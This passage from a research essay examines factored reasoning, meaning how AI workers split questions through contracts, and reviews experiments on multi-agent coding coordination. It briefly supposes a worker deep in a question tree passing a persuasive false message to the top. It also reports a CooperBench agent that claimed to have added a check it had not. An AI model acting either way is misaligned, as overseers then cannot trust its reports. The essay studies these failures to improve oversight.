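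Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 70B, Meta's 2024 model, and gave the competing methods a similar amount of computation. On the length task, splitting began to do better than step-by-step reasoning between five and seven words. When the task was to join one letter from each word in a list, splitting began to do better between 10 and 20 words if the model had seen only general examples, and between 20 and 50 if it had seen examples of the same task. Stronger models can probably handle longer lists before they benefit from splitting.

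The gain on harder problems has to outweigh the risk of errors in splitting and merging. Let φᵤ be the chance that the model solves the whole problem directly, φ_d the chance that it splits the problem correctly, and φₘ the chance that it merges the answers correctly. If the success rates on the subproblems are s₁ to sₙ, the chance of success through splitting is

φ_d × φₘ × s₁ × … × sₙ

None of the success rates can exceed 1, so splitting can beat the direct attempt only if φ_d × φₘ is greater than φᵤ. Suppose a model splits a problem correctly 95 per cent of the time and merges the answers correctly at the same rate. The product is about 90 per cent. If the model could solve the problem directly 92 per cent of the time, splitting would make it less reliable, even with perfect answers to every subproblem. By the same reasoning, splitting can help only if each subproblem is easier than the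 original.

The formula assumes that every subproblem needs a correct answer, but Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also let the model repair mistakes while merging. If the model fails to declare a dependency properly, a worker might receive the instruction "Reverse the following list:" with nothing after it. The merging step includes the original problem, so the model can detect that the list is missing and try to solve the whole problem directly. This helps with small problems but not with those too large to solve without splitting.

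The bus example would not have produced a blank, because neither worker needed the other's price. The scheduler would therefore have treated the two questions as independent. They were connected by a decision that neither question mentioned, and a list of dependencies between answers would not include that decision.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that single agents did better than multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked steps, when both had the same budget of thinking tokens. This counts against splitting a question to get more accurate answers, but overseers may still want to split it if that makes the reasoning easier to check.

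### A puzzle that fits through the interface

Splitting can go much further when the interface carries everything the next worker needs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrates this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A system called MAKER gave each step to a separate agent and completed over a million steps without an error.

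The positions of the disks fully describe the state of the puzzle. Given these positions and a fixed solution method, a worker can find the next move without knowing how earlier workers chose theirs. The method leaves the worker no choices to report. A checker can test each move against the rules and the method, and if every move is right, the whole solution is right.

The remaining problem is ordinary mistakes. A worker that is right 99 per cent of the time has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times, until one answer is k votes ahead, and discards responses that show signs of being unreliable. Suppose each vote has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes are for the same move. The chance that the wrong move wins is then

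1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, the chance of getting a given move wrong is about one in a million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four, the chance of completing them all correctly rises to about 99 per cent. These success rates are made up, but they illustrate how quickly voting can reduce random errors.

Voting would not have helped the city with its buses. If a hundred workers price the chargers and all assume depot charging, they will agree on £5 million. Voting can correct a worker who misapplies a clear instruction, but not an assumption that most of the voters share.

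### The case against splitting

Sceptics of factored reasoning doubt that most important problems can be divided like the Tower of Hanoi. They accept that people can divide some kinds of work, such as production line work. But they argue that supervising advanced AI this way would require dividing a very wide range of problems, then dividing the parts again, and that a single part that can't be divided easily could spoil the result.

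Sceptics draw much of their evidence from ordinary working life. Suppose a business owner who knows what the business needs drafts an agreement with a lawyer who knows the law. Sceptics expect that an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better agreement. People have had strong reasons for centuries to find a way to combine knowledge held by different people, and the sceptics see no good general solution.

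An engineer's version of the objection applies directly to contracts. On projects that combined lasers, electronics and software, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and an electronics problem sometimes disappeared when the team realised it had misunderstood what the users needed. The engineers found these solutions because they constantly explained their work to each other and knew a good deal about each other's parts. A contract that required the laser specialist to treat the algorithm as given would have ruled out the best solution. Adding fields to the contract would not solve this. The workers would need a way to reopen it, and somebody would have to understand enough of the whole to see when that was worthwhile.

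Sceptics also cite the relay experiment. One participant said that players spent their turns trying to catch up with the notes and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Goldhaber and Evans drew a more cautious conclusion. The ten-minute turns also made the test severe. One researcher who was more hopeful about factored reasoning predicted beforehand that the relay would probably fail on the harder problems, and later said that 30-minute turns would have made him significantly more optimistic.

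Supporters reply that copies of the same AI model would have less reason to compete with each other than office workers do, so a large group of them might avoid much of the politics that slows down companies. Sceptics answer that honest people with the same goals still struggle to share what they know. Early in the Covid pandemic, the residents of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about which activities were safe, even though they trusted each other to be honest. They negotiated far less after switching to a system in which people could do as they liked but paid the house $1 for each "microcovid", a small unit of infection risk.

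The story supports the sceptics' claim that coordination is difficult even without conflicting interests, but it also shows that a well-chosen interface can make it much easier. The residents no longer had to justify each outing to the others, because they could express its risk as a single number. This was possible only because they had a common unit of risk, and many subquestions have no equivalent.

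Honest workers could also pass on bad arguments. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each worker above may pass it on, even if it is false. In a very large tree, the most persuasive messages could reach the top instead of the most accurate ones. A contract whose answer is a single price leaves little room for such a message, but one with a prose field for assumptions leaves more.

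The supporters' most promising reply is that a company has to train each employee in a new way of working, while developers can work out a detailed protocol once and give it to every copy of a model. Careful contracts might therefore be worthwhile for models even if they would be too cumbersome for an office. One prominent sceptic accepted this argument, but thought that if AI systems need such protocols to do better than human organisations, researchers should make the protocols central to their proposals and test them on people first.

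## Does writing contracts first expose hidden dependencies?

A contract written before the work starts can include only what its writer already knows or thinks to ask about, no matter how much detail AI workers could follow.

Contracts could help with hidden dependencies in three ways that are easy to confuse. They could *expose* a dependency, so that people learn about it before combining the parts. They could *prevent* a clash, so that the parts fit together. They could also help people *detect* a clash, which means noticing after the parts are combined that the result is wrong.

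Suppose the city has already bought chargers for its bus depot, and the splitter mentions this in both subquestions as background. Both workers will assume overnight charging, so their prices will be compatible. The splitter has prevented the clash, perhaps without noticing that battery size depends on where the buses charge. In the earlier version, the workers exposed that dependency by reporting conflicting assumptions about charging. The total would still have been wrong if the asker had added the prices without comparing the reports. The city might then have detected the clash only when a manufacturer quoted £65 million for a fleet budgeted at £53 million.

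Most of the relevant experiments measure whether the parts fit together, so they provide better evidence on whether contracts prevent mismatches than on whether writing them reveals dependencies that people hadn't known about.

### The argument for writing contracts first

The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody can notice the dependency before the work starts.
2. A contract can state it briefly.
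3. The workers read that statement in the same way and keep to it.
4. If the contract omits a dependency, the omission shows up as a blank or a clash before anyone combines the parts.

If the first three premises hold for a dependency, the contract deals with it in advance. The last one is a safety net for the rest. Let q be the share of dependencies that contracts deal with in advance, and r the share of the remainder that show up in time. The total share caught before anyone combines the parts is

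q + (1 − q) × r

Suppose each of the first three premises holds for 80 per cent of dependencies, independently of the others. Then q is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Contracts catch about 90 per cent of dependencies in time if r is also 80 per cent, but only about 61 per cent if r is 20 per cent. These invented figures show how much the result depends on what happens to the dependencies that nobody wrote down.

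### Dependencies that appear during the work

Some dependencies don't exist when the splitter writes the contracts. In the price-cache case, the rule that every price change must clear the cached copy didn't exist until the cache did. Other dependencies exist from the start, but people recognise them only when well into the work.

Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, describe a project with both problems. Developers at Lucent Technologies in Britain and Germany were building a telecommunications product together. The company had divided the work so that each component belonged to one site, and the groups had written interface specifications, mostly diagrams of the sequence of messages between processes. Herbsleb and Grinter held ten interviews about the difficulties of working across sites, then eight about integration, which had turned out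 to be the hardest part.

The specifications lacked many essential details, including the types of some messages and developers' assumptions about performance. Groups filled these gaps with different assumptions, and often nobody noticed until they first tried to integrate the components. In many other cases, developers foresaw a conflict and agreed on a refinement with the people on the other side of the interface. Herbsleb and Grinter doubted that anyone could have eliminated the need for these refinements, because the refinements often drew on knowledge gained during the design work.

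This is fairly strong evidence that people can't notice every dependency in advance. These developers knew where the interfaces were and had tried to specify them, but they still had to do some of the work to learn what the specifications needed to contain. Sometimes they didn't know there was anything to ask. Two developers at the same site discovered only because of a casual conversation that they had made contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would carry a particular chip. They then settled the matter in minutes.

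The study doesn't show that early contracts are useless, because a contract with a field for message types might have prompted somebody to ask about them and write them down. It also covers only one project, whose developers had to cope with two languages, two engineering cultures and some initial distrust, so we can't use it to estimate what share of dependencies a better specification would have caught. Herbsleb and Grinter advised splitting work between sites, as far as possible, only when people understand the product well and its interfaces are likely to stay stable, conditions that a splitter with an open question seldom meets.

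*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tests a planner that schedules coding agents' tasks once someone has listed the dependencies. Each task comes with a list of the files it will change, called its scope, and a list of the contracts its code relies on. The planner keeps tasks with overlapping scopes from running at the same time, and it schedules a change to a contract to be merged before any code that relies on it. Muku built both the planner, which is part of a system called Nerveplane, and NP-Bench, the benchmark that tests it.

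In nine scripted scenarios, the agents' work integrated cleanly once without coordination, four times when agents were warned about a teammate's edits, and all nine times with the planner. There were 13 merge conflicts without coordination, 12 with warnings, and none with the planner. However, the agents were simulated, and each made a compatible edit if the planner had reassigned its task or a warning had reached it in time, and an incompatible one otherwise. The perfect score therefore mostly shows that the planner produced the right assignments from the lists it received.

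Muku entered those lists by hand and describes generating them automatically as "unbuilt work", so the result assumes that somebody has already noticed the dependencies. For the price service, a list of functions would have shown A changing get_price and update_price, and B adding bulk_update. The planner would have found no connection unless somebody had declared that B relied on how the service updates prices. Listing whole files might have worked better. If both tasks changed the same file, the planner would have run them at different times, and B could have started from code that already contained the cache. That caution would have prevented the clash even though nobody had foreseen the cache.

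### How much the contract has to contain

Even if somebody notices a dependency in time, the contract helps only if it is much shorter than the work it describes. Engineers who verify large systems have found this hard. *You assume, we guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) reports that the success of assume-guarantee reasoning "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for the rest of the system.

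*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports the most direct test of how much detail coding agents need. The test used 51 Python classes from an existing benchmark, each with at least three functions. In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents wrote alternate functions without seeing each other's code, and a program pasted their work together. All the agents were Claude Sonnet 4.

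Chacón Sartori made a clash likely by telling one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which store each record under a key such as a student's name. The single agent had no such instruction. It could also see the class's constructor, the code that sets up its data, while the two agents had to write their own.

The agents received descriptions at four levels of detail. The two most detailed levels named the data structure, with instructions such as adding a job to the "job_listings list". The third level might say only "Publish positions", and the fourth gave only each function's signature (its name and inputs). The table shows the average share of tests passed.

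| Description | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full text with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full text without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short text that does not name the data structure | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Two agents passed more than twice as many tests with full descriptions as with bare signatures, and Chacón Sartori concludes that specifications coordinate agents. But the extra detail raised the single agent's score by 32.8 points, almost as much as the 33.6 points it added for two agents, even though the single agent had nobody to coordinate with. If the detail had worked mainly by settling disagreements between agents, the gap between the single-agent and two-agent scores should have narrowed as the descriptions became fuller, but it stayed at roughly 30 to 35 points.

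In a follow-up with 50 classes, hiding the constructor from the single agent as well reduced the gap but didn't change this pattern. The two agents scored 21.8 points below the single agent with full descriptions and 19.9 points below it with bare signatures. The relative losses give some support to the coordination explanation, since removing detail lowered the two agents' score by 58 per cent and the single agent's by 37 per cent. But much of the benefit probably came simply because a programmer with a fuller description of a function is more likely to write it correctly.

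Both agents needed to know only that the class keeps its students in a dictionary, the detail that settled the clash. A contract can state this kind of dependency in one line, provided that its author knows about it. Here the author did, since the full descriptions named data that the original constructor had already set up. Someone who splits an open question has no finished solution to describe, and so may not know which dependencies to state.

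Parnas would also have wanted to hide that line, since a class is normally one module and the line reveals how it stores its data. Chacón Sartori gave alternate functions to different agents to create as many dependencies between them as possible. In a class that keeps students' marks, one agent wrote the function that records a score, and the other wrote the function that averages a student's scores, so both had to know how the class stored them. If one agent had written everything that touched the stored scores, and the other had used them only through function calls, the data structure would not have needed to be in a contract. Having to reveal so much about a module's internals in a contract is a sign that the work was split in the wrong place. The experiment may therefore understate how well contracts work when the split is good.

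### Workers who read a contract differently

A clear statement helps only if it changes what the workers do. Chacón Sartori's follow-up tested this by showing both agents the original constructor and telling them to keep it unchanged. The two agents' average score across the four levels of detail rose from 41.2 to 56.6 per cent, so sharing the data structure helped. But a single agent that also saw the constructor scored 72.3 per cent, 15.7 points higher.

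Chacón Sartori attributes the remaining gap to coordination, not to the injected preferences. The design can't establish that, because both agents still had their instructions about lists and dictionaries. An agent told to store data in lists may have written list code even though the constructor it was given created a dictionary. The experiment included no pair of agents without these preferences and no single agent with one. In the main experiment, the split agents also ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. The gap could come from coordination, the misleading instructions or the extra variation.

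The run shows that workers can share an exact statement and still produce parts that don't fit together, at least when another instruction conflicts with it. Chacón Sartori argues that such conflicts are realistic, because developers reuse old instructions and configure agents differently. That is plausible, but we can infer little from it about how large the gap would be in everyday work.

Agents in NP-Bench followed their instructions more reliably. In the test with live agents, one agent changed an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents. Another agent, whose copy of the code still had the old field, wrote a function to add up invoices. The two changes merged without a conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field.

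Every run failed without coordination, as did every run in which the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. Its replies show that it knew something might change but used the old field anyway. When the planner supplied the exact new field and its unit, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all five, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. In another test, none of five agents edited a file that the planner had told them to leave alone.

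These runs suggest that capable agents will usually keep to a specific contract when nothing contradicts it, and that a stronger model can't make up for a missing contract, because the new field was nowhere in the second agent's copy of the code. But the planner gave better and earlier information than the warning did, and it also controlled the order of merging. Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate these effects. The planner also had the details of the change in advance. An agent that was still deciding between dollars and cents could only have sent a vaguer message.

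People misread written instructions too. On the Lucent project, the documentation told testers to leave a field blank to see all the faults on the system. One tester typed the word "blank". The developer at the other site couldn't reproduce the resulting problems. It took several weeks, and a trip to watch the tester, to find the cause.

The developers also made agreements they didn't record. One component's author had agreed with colleagues that their component would check all data before sending it to his. The testers didn't know this, so they sent his component bad data and filed several bug reports when it failed. A similar problem arose when a developer left and the replacement didn't know what the original developer had agreed to. In a question tree, a splitter who answers one worker's query privately can cause the same trouble unless the answer goes into the contract.

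### Omissions that leave no blank

A contract may still expose a dependency that the splitter overlooked, as the bus workers' lists of assumptions did. But the omission can also stay hidden, as happened on the Lucent project. Developers there tested their components before integration by writing simulators of the other groups' code. Each simulator reflected what its developer expected of the real component, so the same wrong expectation could shape both a component and its test. Herbsleb and Grinter found that this hid conflicting assumptions until integration. Similarly, when a worker fills a gap with a guess, no blank remains to reveal the gap, and a local check based on the same guess will pass.

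A better local check would start from what the whole system has to do. In *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu break the system's requirements into requirements on its components, aiming to predict how the system will behave before it is assembled. This relies less on each developer's guesses, but somebody still has to know which system requirements matter.

Another approach is to compare the finished parts. Chacón Sartori wrote a program that compares the structure of two agents' code before merging it. For example, it can report that one agent created "students" as a list while the other created it as a dictionary. The program doesn't use a language model or run the code.

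Chacón Sartori counted a class as a failure if the merged code passed fewer than half of its tests. Of the classes the detector flagged, 43.5 per cent were failures with full descriptions and 96.7 per cent with bare signatures. Most of this increase arose because more classes failed with bare signatures. With full descriptions, 18 of the 51 classes failed, so random flagging would have been right about 35 per cent of the time. With bare signatures, 43 failed, which raises that figure to about 84 per cent. The detector therefore beat chance by about 8 percentage points with full descriptions and 12 with bare signatures.

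Across all levels of detail, the detector flagged 62.9 per cent of the 124 failures and missed the other 46. It can't detect, for example, that two agents both use dictionaries but give the same entry different names. Some of the missed failures may have had nothing to do with coordination. But the conditions favoured the detector, because the experiment was designed to create clashes between lists and dictionaries, which are easy for such a program to find. A checker comparing two prose answers would have only the workers' reports to go on.

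Finding a clash also doesn't show how to resolve it. In a further experiment with 53 classes, a third agent merged code that two agents had written from bare signatures.

| What the merging agent received besides the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Signatures | 52.7% |
| Signatures and a report of the clashes | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description and a report of the clashes | 82.3% |

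When only the signatures were available, the reports made no difference on average. In the class that keeps students' marks, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests without a report and only 2 with one. The report described the two agents' disagreement about lists and dictionaries, but the merging agent could not tell which the tests required.

Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is enough to repair the damage. But a merging agent that has the full description of a class and can rewrite all of its code is close to a single agent. A single agent with the full description and the constructor passed 88.3 per cent of the tests without any code from the other two, so their work added almost nothing measurable. Giving one agent the full description is a sensible way to get a working class, but an overseer can't do this if the task was split because nobody can handle the whole of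 it.

It is also unclear why simply pasting the two halves together passed 0 per cent of the tests in this experiment but 24.6 per cent in the main experiment at the same level of detail. A possible clue is in the published code for the class of students, where both agents identified students by number, although the signatures they were supposed to follow used names. If many agents ignored the signatures, or never received them, the merging agent was repairing more than the intended clash.

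Chacón Sartori repeated the main experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and found much the same pattern. The two-agent result fell from 61.1 to 25.4 per cent as the descriptions lost detail. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may produce more compatible designs when details are missing, so the percentages are less informative than how the work failed.

### Learning assumptions from the parts

If people overlook their own assumptions, a program might be able to work them out. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, showed how to do this for software that engineers can describe as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. Suppose a system has two parts, M₁ and M₂, and somebody wants to prove that it always has property P. By the assume-guarantee rule, it is enough to find an assumption A such that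 M₁ guarantees P whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A. The method searches for A as follows:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption about how M₂ behaves.
2. A model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach, tests whether M₁ guarantees P under that assumption. If it doesn't, the checker returns a sequence of events that leads to a violation. The learner then strengthens the assumption to rule out that sequence, and the checker tries again.
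3. Once M₁ passes, the checker tests whether M₂ satisfies the assumption. If it does, the proof is complete.
4. If M₂ doesn't satisfy the assumption, the checker returns a sequence of events that M₂ allows and the assumption forbids. The method tries this sequence on M₁. If P fails, the system has a real fault. If P doesn't fail, the assumption was stricter than necessary, so the learner weakens it and returns to step 2.

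Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a communication channel made of two parts, Input and Output. Input accepts a message, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. Output delivers the message and then acknowledges it. The goal is to prove that the channel delivers each message before accepting the next.

The learner's first proposed assumption lets Output send acknowledgements at any time. The checker finds that Input could then accept a message, send it, receive an acknowledgement and accept a second message before Output had delivered the first. The learner therefore rules out an acknowledgement that comes straight after a message arrives. Input now passes the check, Output satisfies the assumption, and the proof is complete. Nobody had to notice in advance that the channel depends on Output delivering a message before acknowledging it.

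A second version of Output can receive several messages before delivering one. It breaks the earlier assumption but does no harm, because Input waits for Output to acknowledge each message before sending the next. The learner weakens the assumption, and after two more rounds it finds one that works. For safety properties like this one, the method always finishes with the right answer if it has enough memory.

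This is the clearest case of a procedure exposing an unstated dependency. *Learning to Divide and Conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou et al., 2008) describes an extension that also works out which events the assumption must include. This is the formal counterpart of discovering that a contract for electric buses needs an entry for where they charge.

However, the method needs a complete model of M₁ and a precise statement of P, so it exposes the dependency only after somebody has designed at least one part. The 2003 paper describes a way to learn the assumption from M₁ alone, before M₂ is available. A splitter could similarly have one subquestion answered first, then work out what that answer requires of the others. A language model could imitate the loop by proposing an assumption and looking for a case in which the assumption holds but the answer fails, but it might overlook such a case,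 whereas a model checker that searches every state of a model can't.

Learning assumptions can also take longer than checking the whole system. Cobleigh and colleagues tried their method on two components of the software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. The learner's fourth assumption had five states and led to the discovery of a real violation of the property. The method's largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of the combined system, so it needed less memory. But it took 8.6 seconds, while the direct check took about half a second.

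In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tested whether the saving in memory would let engineers verify larger systems. They tried every two-way split of each system, used two verification tools, and enlarged the systems by adding repeated tasks. The split approach handled larger systems than a direct check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging. Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005) had reported significant savings from a version of the approach built into a different kind of model checker, so the savings depend partly on the tool.

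These results matter most where checking the whole is a real alternative. An overseer who can't check a whole research plan, however hard they try, may accept a lot of work to find the right assumptions. But even for that overseer, the attempt to divide every system in every possible way is a warning, because most of the divisions didn't help, even with a program to find the assumptions.

### Drafting, trying and revising

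Since some dependencies appear only during the work, a splitter could plan to write each contract more than once. The workers would make a quick, rough attempt at their subquestions using draft contracts, then report the choices they made and anything they needed to know. The splitter would compare these reports and revise the contracts before asking for full answers.

In the electric bus example, an hour of rough work might reveal the conflict over charging. A worker who looked at on-route charging might also find that 100 buses were too few, and so challenge a figure the draft contract had treated as settled.

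Several of the findings above fit this approach. The Lucent developers refined their interfaces using what they learned from designing the components. The learning algorithm starts with a poor assumption and improves it each time the checker finds a counterexample. *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, applies the same idea across the stages of a project. Developers first build abstract models of the system's behavior, and the assumptions from that stage help check the code they write later.

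The trial helps only if what the workers learn reaches the people who do the final work. Muku tested something close to this with a program that had two interchangeable ways of checking users' identities. The team had approved one, but the code didn't show which. Agents without a record of the decision chose the wrong one every time. When an earlier session had recorded the decision, agents in a new session chose correctly every time, with both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in five runs each.

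A trial pass has drawbacks. The splitter has to compare every worker's choices with every other worker's, which means 45 pairs for ten workers. Workers may stick to their rough answers in the final round. A quick attempt may also end before the worker reaches the decision that matters. An agent asked to speed up the price service might spend its trial measuring which functions were slow, and consider a cache only when the real work began.

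Using new workers for the final round would help with some of this. They would have no rough answers to defend, and they could not fill gaps in the written contract with private understandings from the trial. If a new worker reported a choice that affected somebody else's answer, the contract would need another revision. None of the experiments described here compared contracts written once with contracts revised after a trial, so it is still unknown how many dependencies the extra round would expose and whether finding them would justify the extra work.

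## Integration failures when coding agents divide the work

Chacón Sartori and Muku decided in advance how their agents would conflict. Other 2026 studies had coding agents build software together and recorded where problems arose.

In some of these studies, each agent starts with its own request, as when two people ask for different changes to the same program and nobody has coordinated them. In another, one agent receives a whole task, splits it and hands the parts to sub-agents. This is closer to factored reasoning, because the main agent acts as the splitter. It knows the full task, writes the instructions and combines the results, so it can write contracts. Agents with separate requests have to discover what they need to agree on, often after they have started work.

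### Two agents with separate requests

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same program. For example, both might need to change the code that saves an image, one to let users alter the image and the other to keep a backup. Each agent could see only its own feature and worked in its own copy of the code, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features could coexist.

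When both agents had finished, the researchers merged their work, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. A trial succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

| Model | One agent: tasks solved | Two agents: tasks solved | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
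| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that agents working together have success rates 30 per cent lower on average than a single agent. They also report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed about 25 per cent of the time when working together, around 50 per cent worse than one agent. The second figure is roughly right as a relative loss, which averages 50 per cent across the three strongest models. The 30 per cent figure doesn't match the published counts, which give an average loss across all five models of about 43 per cent of the single agent's successes, or 15 percentage points. Another calculation in the paper weights each level of difficulty equally and gives a loss of 41 per cent.

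Newer models have since replaced these, so the success rates are out of date and less interesting than the effect of the messages. Averaged over the five models, pairs succeeded 17.1 per cent of the time when they could send messages and 17.6 per cent when they couldn't. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5's success rate rose from 14 per cent without messages to 20 per cent with them. But it was 28 per cent in both cases once the researchers also tried resolving conflicts automatically, because the agents had mostly used their messages to avoid conflicts that software could resolve afterwards.

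### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination, which means agreeing who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which means agreeing what the code should do. In one of their cases, two agents divided a file by line number and kept to the division, but the merged program failed because the agents had never discussed which values their code should use for certain parameters.

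Early planning helped with the spatial part of coordination. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4 per cent of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent of other runs. Agents in runs without conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times on average, against 22.5) and sent more plans for each question they asked. These differences are observational, so planning may not have caused all of them. But runs with an early plan had fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels, so the planners probably didn't just have easier tasks.

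The instructions may explain why the agents concentrated on location. Each agent had to prevent any merge conflict, specify exact file paths and line numbers, and divide shared files into non-overlapping sections. The agents also had to share their approach, but the instructions included nothing about agreeing on names, data formats or values. A contract with fields for these might have helped more than the free-form messages did, though nobody tested one.

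Khatua and colleagues read 50 unsuccessful runs by hand to find out why pairs failed. They attributed 42 per cent to wrong expectations, where one agent explained what it was doing but the other proceeded as if that work would not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a commitment. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures, such as when one agent asked which approach the other preferred and never got an answer.

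These percentages represent only 21, 16 and 13 runs, and sorting the runs took considerable judgement. If they are even roughly right, most of the failures happened after the relevant agent had been told what it needed to know or had made the right promise, so writing the dependency down would not have been enough. The other agent couldn't see the promised check because it was working in a separate copy. Khatua and colleagues therefore recommend making commitments that a partner can check, such as a pasted function signature or the exact place to insert code, and testing the combined program before either agent declares the work safe.

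### Requests that have to share an interface

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 instances. Each instance combines a task from an existing benchmark with a second request for the same program, and the researchers could identify the dependency between the two. People wrote some of the second requests, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the rest, and the researchers checked every instance by hand.

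In the 85 "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions conflict, but a solution that satisfies both requests exists. For example, one request adds a way to select fields and the other adds compact output, and each agent makes its new option the next argument of the same function. Giving each option a separate parameter would work. In the other 70 pairs, labelled "complementary", the two pieces of code have to work through a shared interface. One agent may write a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

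The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A planner with both requests and two sub-agents | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, each shown both requests, with messages | 56% | 83% |
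| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Working separately hurt results far more on the contradictory pairs. Two agents with no information about each other still produced matching interfaces more than half the time, probably because the existing code and the wording of the requests gave both the same clues about names and formats, as conventions often do for human programmers.

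Even a perfect local check does little to guarantee joint success. Mediratta and colleagues let each agent on a contradictory pair of requests run the official tests for its own request while it worked, but joint success was only 38 per cent. A single agent with both requests and all the tests reached 98 per cent, so the tasks were well within the model's ability.

However, many of these failures were easy to see. In 58 per cent of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two worked. Git reported a merge conflict in 98 per cent of those cases.

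Hidden coupling was more common when the requests shared an interface. In 53 per cent of those failures, the code merged without a conflict, but the program then failed because its two halves used different names, function signatures or data shapes. A contract would normally record these details. A line stating that the lookup function returns a dictionary would settle the mismatch in the example above, if somebody knew before the work began that one agent would call the other's function.

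This figure shows what tends to go wrong when two pieces of work depend on each other and nobody has defined the connection. It doesn't show how often programmers should expect such failures, because Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that interact.

### Messages that arrive too late

The agents in ParallACT usually recognised what they needed to discuss. They talked about the part of the program that connected the two requests in 76 per cent of conversations about complementary pairs and 88 per cent of those about contradictory pairs. They reached a specific agreement about names, signatures or who would edit what in 74 per cent of conversations about complementary pairs and 59 per cent of those about contradictory pairs.

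But the agents often agreed too late or didn't carry out what they had agreed. They never read roughly a third of the messages they received, and read only 21 to 23 per cent before making their first edit. They tended to check for messages at the start and end of a turn, by which time they had already committed to a design. In some pairs, the agents agreed on a correct joint design, but each left the merging to the other. Other pairs failed because of small differences in variable names or quotation marks.

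The message channel therefore exposed many of the dependencies but didn't prevent the clashes. A contract that the agents receive before starting has a clear advantage, because they can't put off reading it until after their first edit. Muku's planner, which gave an agent the exact name and unit of a changed field, is consistent with this.

Showing both requests to both agents helped more than messages alone. On contradictory pairs, the agents then assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85 per cent of conversations, and merge conflicts fell from 67 to 18 per cent of runs. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the rest. In 15 per cent of conversations, though, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew. That works for two small requests, but not when an overseer has split a task because it was too large for one worker.

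More information about past work could also do harm. When Mediratta and colleagues showed two agents taking turns the history of earlier edits, overwriting rose from 15 to 30 per cent of handovers. Without the history, an agent sometimes treated its predecessor's code as part of the program and extended it. An agent with the history could see that another agent had written the code for a different purpose, and often replaced it as a mistaken attempt at its own request. A splitter who passes on everything one worker did could encourage the next to reopen settled decisions.

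### A planner that sees both requests

The planner in ParallACT comes closest to a splitter. It received both requests, had to delegate each to a separate sub-agent, and was told not to write any code itself. In this arrangement, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58 per cent on 50 pairs and 77 per cent on 35, respectively two and three pairs fewer than a single agent that did all the work. The samples are too small to show whether delegation caused any loss.

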